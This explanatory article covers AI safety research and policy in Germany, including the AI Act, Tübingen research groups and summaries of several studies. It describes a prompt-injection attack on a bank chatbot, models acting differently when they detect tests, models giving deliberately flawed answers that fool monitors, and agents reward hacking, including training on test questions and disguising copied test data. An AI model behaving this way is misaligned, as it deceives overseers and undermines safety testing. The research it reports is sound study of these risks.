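# AI safety research and advocacy in Germany

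## Who works on AI safety in Germany, and what they mean by it

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm from behaviour that nobody intended. In Germany, research groups at universities and public institutes, some companies and some federal authorities do this work. A think tank in Berlin, several civil society organisations and a few volunteer groups try to shape policy on AI safety or bring more people into the field.

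People who work on AI safety in Germany do not all mean the same thing by "safety", partly because German uses one noun, *Sicherheit*, for both the safety of a car and the security of a lock. *KI-Sicherheit* (*KI* is the German abbreviation for AI) can therefore mean either AI safety or AI security. A good deal of German research that an English speaker would call AI safety is also described as trustworthy AI instead.

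### Safety, security and trustworthy AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe AI system in its glossary as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. People who come to the subject because they worry about very capable AI tend to care most about malfunctions, and above all about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

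AI security is about protection from attackers. The same glossary defines it fairly narrowly, as resilience against things like cyberattacks and leaks of a model's code. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, has a broader scope. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes research on attacks on AI systems, the use of AI to defend other computer systems, and attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. A German official who talks about AI security may therefore be referring to a hacked chatbot or to a phishing email written with AI.

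Trustworthy AI is the usual term in German and EU research policy for AI that is reliable, lawful, fair and explainable. The European Commission says the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, aims to foster trustworthy AI. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) uses the term for much of its work. DFKI's *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit* describes CERTAIN and MISSION KI as part of the centre's response to the risks of general-purpose AI. CERTAIN is a research centre that works towards guarantees for AI systems and studies human oversight. MISSION KI is a project on certifying AI, with small and medium-sized companies in mind.

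In practice, the different meanings of AI safety overlap. The BSI has had a competence centre for AI since 2019, and its topics include fairness, explainability and non-discrimination alongside security. BSI staff have also worked with Germany's technical inspection associations on requirements for AI in transport, where traffic-sign recognition has to cope with bad weather and dirty signs. Most English speakers would call these safety problems rather than security problems, because no attacker causes them.

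To illustrate the differences, suppose a bank lets a chatbot act on its customers' accounts. When a customer types a request, the chatbot looks up the balance and recent payments, and it can transfer money, cancel a standing order or block a card without an employee being involved.

A safety researcher would want to know what this chatbot does when nobody is attacking it. A customer might ask it to "clear out" an old savings account, meaning cancel the standing orders, and it might transfer the savings away. Or, if the bank trained it to keep complaints low, it might learn to reassure people about failed payments when it should report them. The researcher would also doubt the bank's tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so good behaviour before launch is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards than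 it seems.

A security specialist would assume that someone wants to steal the money. The obvious attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides text in material the model reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Here the attacker could send the customer one cent and use the payment reference to order a transfer of the whole balance. When the customer asks about recent payments weeks later, the chatbot reads the order and may transfer the money. On the BSI's broader understanding, the specialist would also look at criminals who use language models to deceive the bank's customers without involving the chatbot.

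Someone working on trustworthy AI would check whether a bank's chatbot serves all customers equally well, whether the bank can explain why it blocked a card, and when an employee can step in. DFKI researchers in Darmstadt found that a language model's answers to safety-critical questions differed significantly depending on the language of the question, so a customer who writes in Turkish might get a worse warning about fraud than one who writes in German.

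All of these groups would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They would probably also do some red-teaming, in which people search for inputs or situations that make the model fail or misbehave. So two German groups can use the same method, even on the same model, for different purposes.

### Where the research happens

Germany has no single national laboratory for AI. The sixteen federal states run the public universities and pay most of their basic costs, while the federal government contributes mainly through project grants. The federal government and the states also jointly fund several large research organisations. The Max Planck Society does basic research, and its institute directors largely choose their own topics. The Helmholtz Association, which gets most of its funding from the federal government, consists of large centres with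 long-term programmes tied to national priorities. One of those centres, CISPA in Saarbrücken, specialises in information security.

DFKI, by contrast, is a non-profit company whose shareholders include both firms and public bodies. It relies largely on project funding, and its work leans towards applications that industry can use. Machine-learning researchers founded ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, in 2018 to keep strong research groups in Europe. It is a network that mostly links groups at existing universities and institutes, though it also has its own institute in Tübingen. The same person can easily hold a university chair, a Max Planck post and an ELLIS membership, so it is hard to say how many separate groups there are.

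Under this arrangement, the federal government cannot order a university or a Max Planck institute to take up AI safety research. It can offer money for the research or set up a body of its own.

### Who makes the policy

In the federal government, the Chancellery coordinates the ministries and resolves disputes between them. The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS), created in 2025, leads on the AI Act, which the economics and justice ministries previously handled together. The interior ministry is responsible for domestic security, and its portfolio includes the BSI. This division roughly matches the terms in use, with the digital ministry dealing with trustworthy AI and its regulation and the interior ministry with AI security. No part of this structure was clearly responsible for AI safety in the narrower sense until Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI)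 began work in August 2026.

The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passes the national laws, but the most important rules on AI come from the EU. The Commission proposes them, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, negotiate and adopt them. This took a little over three years for the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* dates the proposal to April 2021, the provisional deal, reached after three days of talks, to 9 December 2023, and the Council's formal adoption to 21 May 2024. The German government's influence was greatest during the negotiations, most visibly in the 2023 dispute over foundation models.

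Once the Act was in force, Germany's main task was to decide which authorities would supervise it. Member states had to name them by 2 August 2025, a deadline BMDS (2025) acknowledged in a draft law dated September of that year. In the Bundestag committee in charge, the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted to recommend an amended version. The far-right AfD and the Greens voted against it and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag record. The resulting law, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline and four days before enforcement of much of the Act began.

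### How the AI Act works

One part of the AI Act sorts uses of AI into four classes of risk. It bans eight practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and a ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring credit, are legal under conditions that include risk assessment, activity logs, documentation, human oversight and a high level of robustness and cybersecurity. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed these conditions to 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas like these and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Chatbots and generators of text or images are classed as limited risk, and the main requirement, in force since August 2026, is that users must be able to tell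 they are dealing with a machine. All other uses, from spam filters to video games, carry no special duties. National authorities do most of the enforcement of these rules. The central one in Germany is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), but the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes a "hybrid" arrangement in which existing supervisors keep their sectors, with the financial regulator BaFin responsible for finance and the states' media authorities for media.

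The other part of the Act concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office, rather than the member states, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and require changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15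 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission therefore enforces the rules closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, while German authorities mostly supervise how AI is used.

Both parts apply to the bank's chatbot. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* lists customer-service chatbots as an example of light regulation, so the main requirement is that customers know they are not talking to a person. If the bank also lets the chatbot decide who gets a loan, it becomes a high-risk system. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses do not include moving money, so a chatbot that could empty an account may face lighter rules under the AI Act than one that can only turn down a loan application. Banking and payments law has to cover the difference. BaFin would supervise the bank, and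 the company that trained the underlying model would answer to the AI Office.

The German supervisor, the Bundesnetzagentur, supports companies as well as enforcing the law. In a speech on the implementing law, the federal government said the agency's mandate covers both innovation policy and coordination. The agency runs an advice desk for companies and is setting up a regulatory sandbox, where smaller firms in particular can develop and test AI systems under supervision. Its president, Klaus Müller, called it an "enabler". The law is only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet on whether one authority can advise companies and police them equally well.

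### The International AI Safety Report

The most widely shared account of AI's risks comes from outside Germany. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has chaired the work since. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to give policymakers in different countries the same evidence to argue from, so it makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates come out in between because important changes in the field can happen within months or even weeks, as Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* when introducing the first update.

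More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for those that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and societies, for example through the labour market. The AI Act uses the same term for dangers that stem from the capabilities of the most powerful models, so a German official and a contributor to the report may mean very different things by it.

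Bengio and colleagues also use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem that comes up in most arguments about AI policy. AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. This matters more for German readers than it might for others, because bias and privacy are central to what German researchers study as trustworthy AI.

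Antonio Krüger, the chief executive of DFKI, represents Germany on the report's Expert Advisory Panel. The German government appointed him for the 2025 edition, and he served again in 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated members. The panel gives technical feedback on drafts, but Bengio has final responsibility for the text, so Krüger's seat does not commit the German government to anything in it.

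Krüger's comments show how the German vocabulary mixes. When the first edition came out, he saw the greatest danger in faulty systems that enter everyday life and slowly influence society. He proposed remedies from trustworthy AI, particularly systems that combine machine learning with formally encoded knowledge, and wanted Germany and Europe to invest in safety-relevant technology rather than rely on regulation alone to contain risks. A year later he was more urgent. "What we don't have yet is an airbag for AI," he said in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. He called for a German AI safety institute to advise the federal government, arguing that other major AI nations were a step ahead. He also repeated his call for more investment in AI research, from which DFKI would presumably benefit.

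Other people at German institutions contributed more directly to the 2026 text. Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen was one of three chapter leads, and Philip Fox of KIRA, a Berlin think tank, was among the four core writers. KIRA's Daniel Privitera advised Bengio during the planning and then consulted for the writing team. Bernhard Schölkopf, also of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, was a senior adviser.

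## AI safety research in Tübingen

Three research groups in Tübingen, a university town south of Stuttgart, describe their work as AI safety. Their leaders arrived between 2023 and 2025 and joined a cluster of machine-learning institutes that had been growing since 2011 for reasons other than AI safety.

### How the cluster grew

*Verkübelt und verkabelt* (Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, 2023) traces the cluster back to the Max Planck Society, which founded the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2011 with sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. Tübingen was attractive because biologists and neuroscientists already worked nearby, and the new institute's researchers took the brain as a model. In 2016 the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart, and companies including Bosch, BMW and Porsche started Cyber Valley, a consortium that tries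 to bring AI research closer to industry. By June 2024 the state had put more than €370 million into it, according to the science news service idw (2024).

Amazon announced in 2017 that it would join Cyber Valley and build a research centre in Tübingen. Opponents formed a loose alliance. According to Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*, a rally in July 2018 "against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge" started a lively public discussion. That November, students occupied a lecture hall. The European Students' Union backed them in *BM75* (2018), objecting to joint research with Amazon and with firms active in military technology, and to the pressure on rents. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, the occupiers wanted more say in university decisions, better basic funding, a strong clause against weapons research and openness about externally funded projects. This seems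 to conflict with the account of the ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn, who recalls general fears rather than concrete demands in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026).

Cyber Valley responded with a Public Advisory Board, a citizens' council, a museum exhibition and many public events. The board reviewed project proposals and made recommendations, but it had no insight into the partner companies' own research, a major concern for the critics. In November 2019, after ushers removed shouting activists from the room, the town council voted to sell Amazon the land. The protests then faded, partly because of the pandemic, and Amazon opened its centre in February 2023. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik describe the active protesters as a fairly small group with a good number of sympathisers. The protesters focused on corporate power, surveillance, weapons and housing, which overlap only a little with AI safety in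 the narrow sense, and Cyber Valley does not list safety research among its responses.

The first link to safety came through robustness, a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. In 2018 the federal research ministry gave €6.6 million over four years for a Tübingen AI Center run jointly by the university and the Max Planck institute. Its coordinator, Matthias Bethge, pointed out in University of Tübingen's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018) that slight pixelation could make a filter for violent images classify them as safe. The centre has had permanent funding since July 2022. It gets €20 million a year, half from the federal government and half from the state. Tübingen AI Center's *National Research Center for cutting-edge AI research in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023) describes this sum as guaranteed until at least 2028.

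The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which started in 2023, created the posts that the three safety researchers now hold. The Hector Foundation promised it €100 million over ten years and the state added €25 million, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. The institute planned to hire up to 15 group leaders and let them choose their subjects. Celestine Mendler-Dünner, one of the first group leaders, said in Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026) that the money allows research with no immediate economic value. Tübingen therefore got safety research without anyone having to decide on a safety programme, because some of the good machine-learning researchers the institute hired worked on safety.

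### The groups and their resources

Jonas Geiping came to Tübingen from the University of Maryland in October 2023 and leads a group on safety and efficiency. He studies attacks on language models, watermarks for generated text, and data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. He also investigates how much a model can do with little computing power, and whether the methods that make models more efficient make them less safe. On his ELLIS Institute Tübingen page, he leaves open whether anyone can make such models safe at all.

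Maksym Andriushchenko followed in September 2025. He has a doctorate from EPFL in Lausanne and had previously worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute. His AI Safety and Alignment group studies mainly agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. "Alignment" means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The group also wants to inform the public about what frontier models can do, and Andriushchenko does more of this than most academics. He led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which urges the European Commission to prepare for AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work. He also mentors newcomers in MATS, an international training programme for safety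 researchers.

Sahar Abdelnabi joined in October 2025 from Microsoft in Cambridge. In Saarbrücken, she co-wrote the 2023 study that introduced indirect prompt injection. Her group, COMPASS, works on agents that people can steer and that can cooperate with one another, with an emphasis on security.

All three also belong to the Max Planck institute and the AI Center, so a single Tübingen paper often lists four institutions. The Tübingen AI Center has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists, and these are the only three groups with "safe" or "safety" in their names. Some other groups in Tübingen do work relevant to safety without using the word. Moritz Hardt's department at the Max Planck institute, Social Foundations of Computation, studies, among other things, when benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) can be trusted. This matters a great deal for safety testing, although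 Hardt studies benchmarks in general. Bethge, who works on computational neuroscience and machine learning, co-authored all three Tübingen-led studies below.

The safety groups share their computers with everyone else on the campus. Tübingen Machine Learning Cloud's *About the ML Cloud* lists 1,013 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and the Tübingen AI Center reports 430 active users. Tübingen Machine Learning Cloud's *System Architecture* lists 120 H100 chips in the newer of the two clusters, or about one for every three to four users. This is enough to test models and retrain small ones, but not to build a frontier model, so the safety groups depend on models that companies publish or rent out.

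In the summer of 2026 the three leaders taught a course together. Geiping's *AI Safety* announced it for master's students, with a lecture and exercises every Monday. The syllabus in the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* covers familiar security topics, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), as well as scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can no longer check unaided) and AI control (preventing harm even if a model is working against its users). The university says it offers the course irregularly.

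The largest joint project began with a British grant. On 10 February 2026, ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* that the British science and technology department would pay five researchers to work full time for two years. The money comes through the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up with companies and philanthropists. Germany had no comparable institute at the time, but German public money does reach the field. One of the studies below acknowledges support from both the federal research ministry and Open Philanthropy, an American foundation.

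The British grant funds research on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. The groups plan to publish tests for this ability, methods for finding it inside a model, and code for increasing or decreasing it. They also plan to publish instructions for making "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it.

### Why test awareness matters

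Safety testers send a model a sample of harmful requests, count how many it carries out, and infer how it will treat such requests in general. This inference only works if the model treats test requests and real ones alike.

Suppose a model carries out 5 percent of the harmful requests it classifies as tests and 40 percent of the rest. A laboratory sends it 1,000 harmful requests, and it classifies 800 as tests. It carries out 40 of those 800 and 80 of the other 200, so the laboratory reports a rate of 12 percent. In ordinary use, the model wrongly classifies only 10 percent of harmful requests as tests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it carries out 5 of the 100 it classifies as tests and 360 of the other 900. That is 36.5 percent, about three times the laboratory's figure.

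Sending more requests does not help, because the laboratory would only get a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The problem gets worse if the developer releases a version that recognises 95 percent of tests but is otherwise the same. The measured rate then drops from 12 to just under 7 percent, and the developer appears to have made the model safer.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to measure how much this matters in real models. They did the work at Microsoft, before Abdelnabi moved to Tübingen, but it is the obvious starting point for the British-funded project. They used three open models with about 32 billion parameters each: QwQ, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 (Distill-Qwen below). All three write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can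 inspect and change their internals.

Abdelnabi and Salem first needed the models to reason about whether they were being tested, so they wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, drawing on AgentHarm, a 2024 agent test set whose lead author was Andriushchenko. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website and the other an obviously fake one. A separate language model then marked passages in the models' reasoning that raised the possibility of a test. Fake addresses made such passages more common, but 36 to 47 percent of the passages came from the realistic requests. Making a test look realistic therefore only partly prevents this reasoning.

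Abdelnabi and Salem then looked for the same suspicion inside the models. A model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over each marked passage and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws one dividing line, to separate suspicious passages from unsuspicious ones. The probe correctly classified 93 to 95 percent of the passages it had not seen. It also gave them a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds roughly to "this is a test".

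To push a model along this direction, they picked the 800 rows of its weights most closely aligned with the direction and added a small multiple of it to each row or subtracted one. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, suspicion appeared in Qwen3's reasoning in 13 percent of cases before any change, in none after the edit that suppressed awareness and in 64 percent after the edit that raised it.

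To test whether behaviour changed too, the researchers used 150 pairs of harmful tasks that the model could carry out with a simple tool, such as forging a university certificate. One version of each task named a real institution and the other something like "Test University". The table gives the percentage of tasks each model carried out.

| Model | Name in the request | Unchanged | Awareness suppressed | Awareness raised |
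|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ | invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 | invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | real | 12.0 | 9.3 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen | invented | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen were more likely to do harm when they suspected a test, presumably because a test harms nobody. A test they recognize would therefore make them look more dangerous than they are. Qwen3 is more worrying because it carried out twice as many harmful tasks with real names when its suspicion was suppressed, so an ordinary test might miss half of this behavior. Because the direction of the effect varies between models, testers cannot simply add a correction to their results.

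The Qwen3 result calls for caution because editing 800 rows of weights can change more than one trait. Qwen3's rate for invented names also rose sharply, and the edits that suppressed awareness could be up to five times as strong as the ones that raised it. Some of the increase may therefore come from general damage to the model's tendency to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem found a significant change in compliance only on the tool tasks, not on HarmBench or their own first set of requests. They suggest that the judging model may have been too crude to detect partial refusals. Their method of finding suspicion also depends on the model writing it down, which a more capable model might not do.

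### Answers that only sound harmful

A test can also go wrong because the testers misread the answer. Alexander Panfilov, a doctoral student of Geiping and Andriushchenko, studied a case of this with colleagues in Tübingen and elsewhere. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model cannot fully be all three when it responds to a harmful request. It is expected to refuse, which makes it less helpful. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some frontier models answer dishonestly instead, giving responses that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them useless.

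This makes a common kind of safety test unreliable. Testers try to get past a model's safeguards and use an automatic monitor, often another language model, to decide whether the answer is harmful. The false answers fooled every monitor in the study that looked only at the output. If a monitor marks 60 out of 100 answers as harmful and 25 of those are false, the model's safeguards failed 35 times, not 60. Here the test exaggerates the danger, whereas with Qwen3 it would have understated it. Some published attacks on language models therefore probably work less well than their inventors thought.

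Panfilov and colleagues found no clear cause for this behaviour, and nobody seems to have asked for it. It varied unpredictably even between models from the same family, though more capable models were better at it. The behaviour may have a benefit, since a criminal who gets a wrong recipe is worse off than one who gets a refusal. But if developers can't predict when a model will deceive criminals, they can't be very sure when it will deceive other people.

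Linear probes applied to a model's internal activity also reliably detected false answers on questions where the researchers could verify the correct answer. The researchers then used the probes to steer the models, to check that the signal they detected affects behaviour. Probes require access to a model's internals, which outside testers usually have only for open models, so a university group can't run the same check on a model that a company offers only over the internet.

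### When one model judges another

Abdelnabi and Salem needed a language model to mark suspicious passages, and most monitors for harmful answers are also language models. Researchers rely on them because human review is slow and expensive, and some outputs are becoming too difficult for people to judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when a model checks the output of a similar model. Geiping advised on all the experiments.

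They first needed a measure of resemblance. Counting how often two models give the same answer is misleading, because two good models will agree a lot just by both being right. Their measure, which they call CAPA, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance from models of that accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80 out of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly would often agree by chance. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds about 1.3 percentage points. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3 percent.

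Suppose both models are right on 75 questions, both choose the same wrong option on 15, and exactly one is right on the remaining 10. They agree on 90 questions, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. If they chose different wrong options on all 15 of those questions, they would agree on only 75 and CAPA would fall to 0.28. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each model was right or wrong and would be 0.69 in both cases. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

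The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives the two options of a question 49 and 51 percent and another gives them 51 and 49, their top answers differ, so a simple count records a disagreement even though their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA instead calculates how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities, which here is about half the time.

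Goel and colleagues used this measure to test nine models as judges of 39 models. They took 8,707 questions from a difficult exam-style benchmark and asked every model each question twice, once as multiple choice and once as an open question. They calculated similarity and accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between similarity and mark was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The largest Qwen2.5 model, for example, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 percent against 41.

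Part of that correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. When the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. They compare this to a recruiter's preference for applicants with a similar background, but shared mistakes may be a simpler explanation for much of it. If a judge wrongly takes C as the answer, it will mark a model that also chose C as right and a model that chose the correct answer as wrong. The practical result is the same as favouritism, and it undermines the usual precaution of not letting a model judge its own answers, because a different model may make the same mistakes.

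The second experiment used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. Safety researchers study this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues did 180 training runs, with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The small models, after training for the task, reached an average accuracy of 79.2 percent. The large models rose from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent after learning from the small models' labels.

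The gains were bigger where the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between the gains and the similarity of the models' mistakes was strong (−0.85) but shrank to −0.35 once the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so making different mistakes seems to be a modest advantage in itself. The researchers also split up the test questions to see where the gains came from. On questions that the small model got wrong but the large one could have learned to answer from correct labels, the large model was right 71.9 percent of the time after training. On questions where only the small model was right, it was right 42.2 percent of the time, so it picked up things that it would not have learned from correct labels alone.

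Their third result matters most for safety. They compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Suppose a company has three models check an agent's work, and each misses 10 percent of serious faults. All three will miss one fault in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if their mistakes are identical, because the second and third models then catch nothing that the first missed.

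The evidence has gaps, most of which Goel and colleagues point out. They showed only correlations. To show a cause, someone would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do well. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, while people mostly use models to write and act. They did not establish why mistakes converge, though the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so it would be worth repeating the comparison to see whether the trend has continued or flattened out.

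### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) looks at post-training, a task that AI companies would very much like to automate. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The resulting base model is knowledgeable but bad at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant and gives it most of its safety behaviour. If AI agents could do this work well, AI development might speed up while people saw less of it.

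Each agent got a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. A full evaluation took 28 runs, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, the use of software functions, health advice and creative writing. The agents were not allowed to train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring or substitute another model. A language model checked the runs for cheating, and any run it flagged got only the base model's score before the agent trained it.

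In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a Google model to write Python functions. It found a dataset, filtered out material that resembled the test and began training on 203,178 examples, far too many for the time available. After losing almost six hours, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. It then fixed a problem with a missing file and used the remaining time for another round of training. The Google model's test score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent, and using Claude cost $4.62.

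The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average score of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the base models without post-training and 51.1 percent for the versions their developers had post-trained. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' post-training adds little, so a point on the science questions counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

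Much of the improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. They already scored 18.1 without any training when the researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt. The best agent's models scored 25.5 percent on the science questions, about the same as random guessing among four options, and 5 percent on competition mathematics, where the official versions scored 29.2 percent.

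Agents did beat the companies on narrow targets. One raised Google's small Gemma model to 89 percent on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google wanted a model that was good at many things and the agent only had to pass one test. But it does show that an agent with one chip can optimise hard for a goal that is easy to measure. Agents also improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and Opus 4.5, from that November, scored 17.1 percent.

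Scores depend heavily on the software that runs the model, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent in the company's own agent program and 7.7 percent in an open-source one. Many agents also stopped after two or three hours, leaving most of their allotted time unused.

The study is relevant to safety because some agents broke the rules, which the researchers had given them and which the agents often repeated in their notes. In the later rounds of testing, the checking model raised 23 flags against five agents. Several agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their own scripts as "synthetic" examples, and Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in such copies, which made them harder to recognise. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, repeatedly failed to train a useful model and submitted a finished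 one from the internet instead. These are examples of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

Another case looks more like forgetting. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use a certain access key to generate training data. After about seven hours and many failed attempts, it used the key for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still take into account. That explanation is less sinister than disobedience, but it still means that users can't rely on an agent to follow a list of prohibitions throughout a long task.

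Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is thin, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 percent and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and another weak model cheated repeatedly. The results do support treating a high score and a clean record as separate things that testers have to check for. Because flagged runs got the base model's score, Opus 4.6 would probably have scored higher if it had followed the rules.

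The researchers acknowledge that the checking model could have made mistakes in both directions. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a checker might also overlook tricks that resemble its own. The other limits are mostly financial. Only the leading agents had three runs per task, and their results varied widely. Agents also had only ten hours on one chip, which is far from how companies do post-training. But the small scale makes the benchmark affordable for a university. Renting the chips for a full evaluation costs at most about $840, and running all 28 tasks at once would take up less than a quarter of Tübingen's newer cluster for ten hours.

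Other researchers soon took up the benchmark, mainly to raise scores on it. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) uses it to compare methods for automatic post-training and includes newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that score higher by giving the agent a more structured workflow. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of practice tasks so that developers can train a model directly to do post-training. Rank and colleagues wanted to track the automation of AI research and study its risks, but their benchmark now also helps people automate that research. This is hard to avoid with any good test of a dangerous or dual-use ability.

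Rank and colleagues would like to use the benchmark to test whether agents respect safety rules while training other models. They suggest asking agents to evade oversight or build a backdoor into a model, and seeing whether they comply. The British grant also covers the safety of AI research and development, so the Tübingen groups have the money to try this. The researchers would have to make sure that the agents don't recognise the request as a test.

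## Research on secure and trustworthy AI beyond Tübingen

Sahar Abdelnabi worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken before moving to Microsoft and then to Tübingen. CISPA is far bigger than the Tübingen safety groups, and its researchers mostly come to AI from computer security. DFKI, which has people in Saarbrücken and Darmstadt, approaches the subject through work on trustworthy AI. A small group in Stuttgart, by contrast, calls its subject AI safety and studies whether language models deceive.

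### CISPA and the model as a weak point

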